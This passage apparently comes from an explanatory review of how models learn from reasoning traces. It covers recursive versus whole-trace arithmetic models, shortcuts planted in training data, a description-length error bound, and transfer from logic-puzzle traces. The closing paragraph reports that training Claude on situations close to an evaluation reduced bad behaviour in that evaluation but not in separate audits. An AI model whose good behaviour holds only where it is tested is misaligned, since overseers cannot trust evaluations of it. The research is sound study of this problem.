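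One model reads the whole trace before writing each new token. The other, a recursive model, solves each step in a separate context. When it works on square(4), its context contains only that expression, and it returns only the answer. Both models learn from the same calculations. The table shows accuracy by trace length, relative to the limit used in training.

| Length of trace | Reads the whole trace | Sees one step at a time |
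|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (in-distribution) | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| Over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The models perform equally well on trace lengths seen in training, but the first performs close to chance once traces are one and a half times as long. It may have learned a shortcut, or it may simply fail on sequences longer than any it has seen, whereas the recursive model's separate contexts mostly stay short.

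Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, a value from an early step always matched the final answer during training but not at test time. The model that read the whole trace got 100% of familiar problems right but only 7% of new ones, and on 92.7% of the new ones it gave the early value as its answer. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, got 87.3% of the new problems right. Five other shortcuts gave similar results.

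Their theoretical argument measures a rule by the number of bits needed to describe it. If a rule of *L* bits fits *n* random training examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on familiar data ≤ (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error rate is about 0.7%. This limit applies to any short rule that fits the training examples, so the intended rule and a shortcut can both do well on similar data.

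Suppose the shortest rule using the whole trace is shorter than any rule that fits the training data using only the current step. The whole-trace rule must then depend on the surrounding text. If it gave the same answers without that text, it would itself be a rule that needs only the current step, and it would be shorter than the shortest such rule, which is a contradiction. So the model gets at least one step right within a training trace but wrong when it sees that step alone.

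The proof assumes that training finds the shortest rule, or at least one this short, which real training may not do. The experiments use six-layer models trained only on arithmetic, but they show that writing out correct steps does not stop a model from using the wrong information. The remedy resembles the extract-then-classify method of Katakkar and colleagues, which also hides everything the model is not supposed to use.

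### Whose reasoning the model learns

Training large pre-trained models on reasoning traces can help them with quite different tasks. Cao and colleagues trained two models with eight billion parameters on symbolic puzzles, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. They then tested the models on five datasets in ordinary language, including detective stories and claims from Twitter. The models scored up to 14.6 points higher than the same models without this training.

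The traces came from two larger models, Qwen and Llama, and which was the better teacher depended on the test. Qwen solved 82% of the logic puzzles and Llama 33%, and students trained on Qwen's traces generally did better on the puzzles. Yet both students got their best average on the realistic datasets after training on Llama's traces for the logic puzzles. The researchers kept traces with wrong answers, so many of Llama's were probably wrong, and the students' gains may not have come from learning correct reasoning. The main comparisons are with untrained students and with the teachers, so they don't rule out that training on the puzzles' answers alone would also have helped.

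Traces in an unfamiliar style can even do harm. *Weasel* (2026) trains agents to operate websites and tests them on unfamiliar ones. Training a reasoning model on another model's traces sometimes made it worse. The paper instead shows the model the expert's action, has it write its own reasoning for that action, and trains it on the result. The correct actions stay the same, so a comparison between training on answers and training on explanations can depend on who wrote the explanations.

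Developers have also tested whether explanations improve the behaviour of AI assistants. Anthropic found that training its model Claude on situations close to an evaluation reduced bad behaviour in that evaluation but not in separate automated audits. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was among the methods that worked best. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related study in which a model read texts explaining its intended values before it learned specific behaviours. The model then followed those values better in new situations. It read the explanations rather than writing them for individual answers, so the study does not show that self-rationalisation would work equally well.
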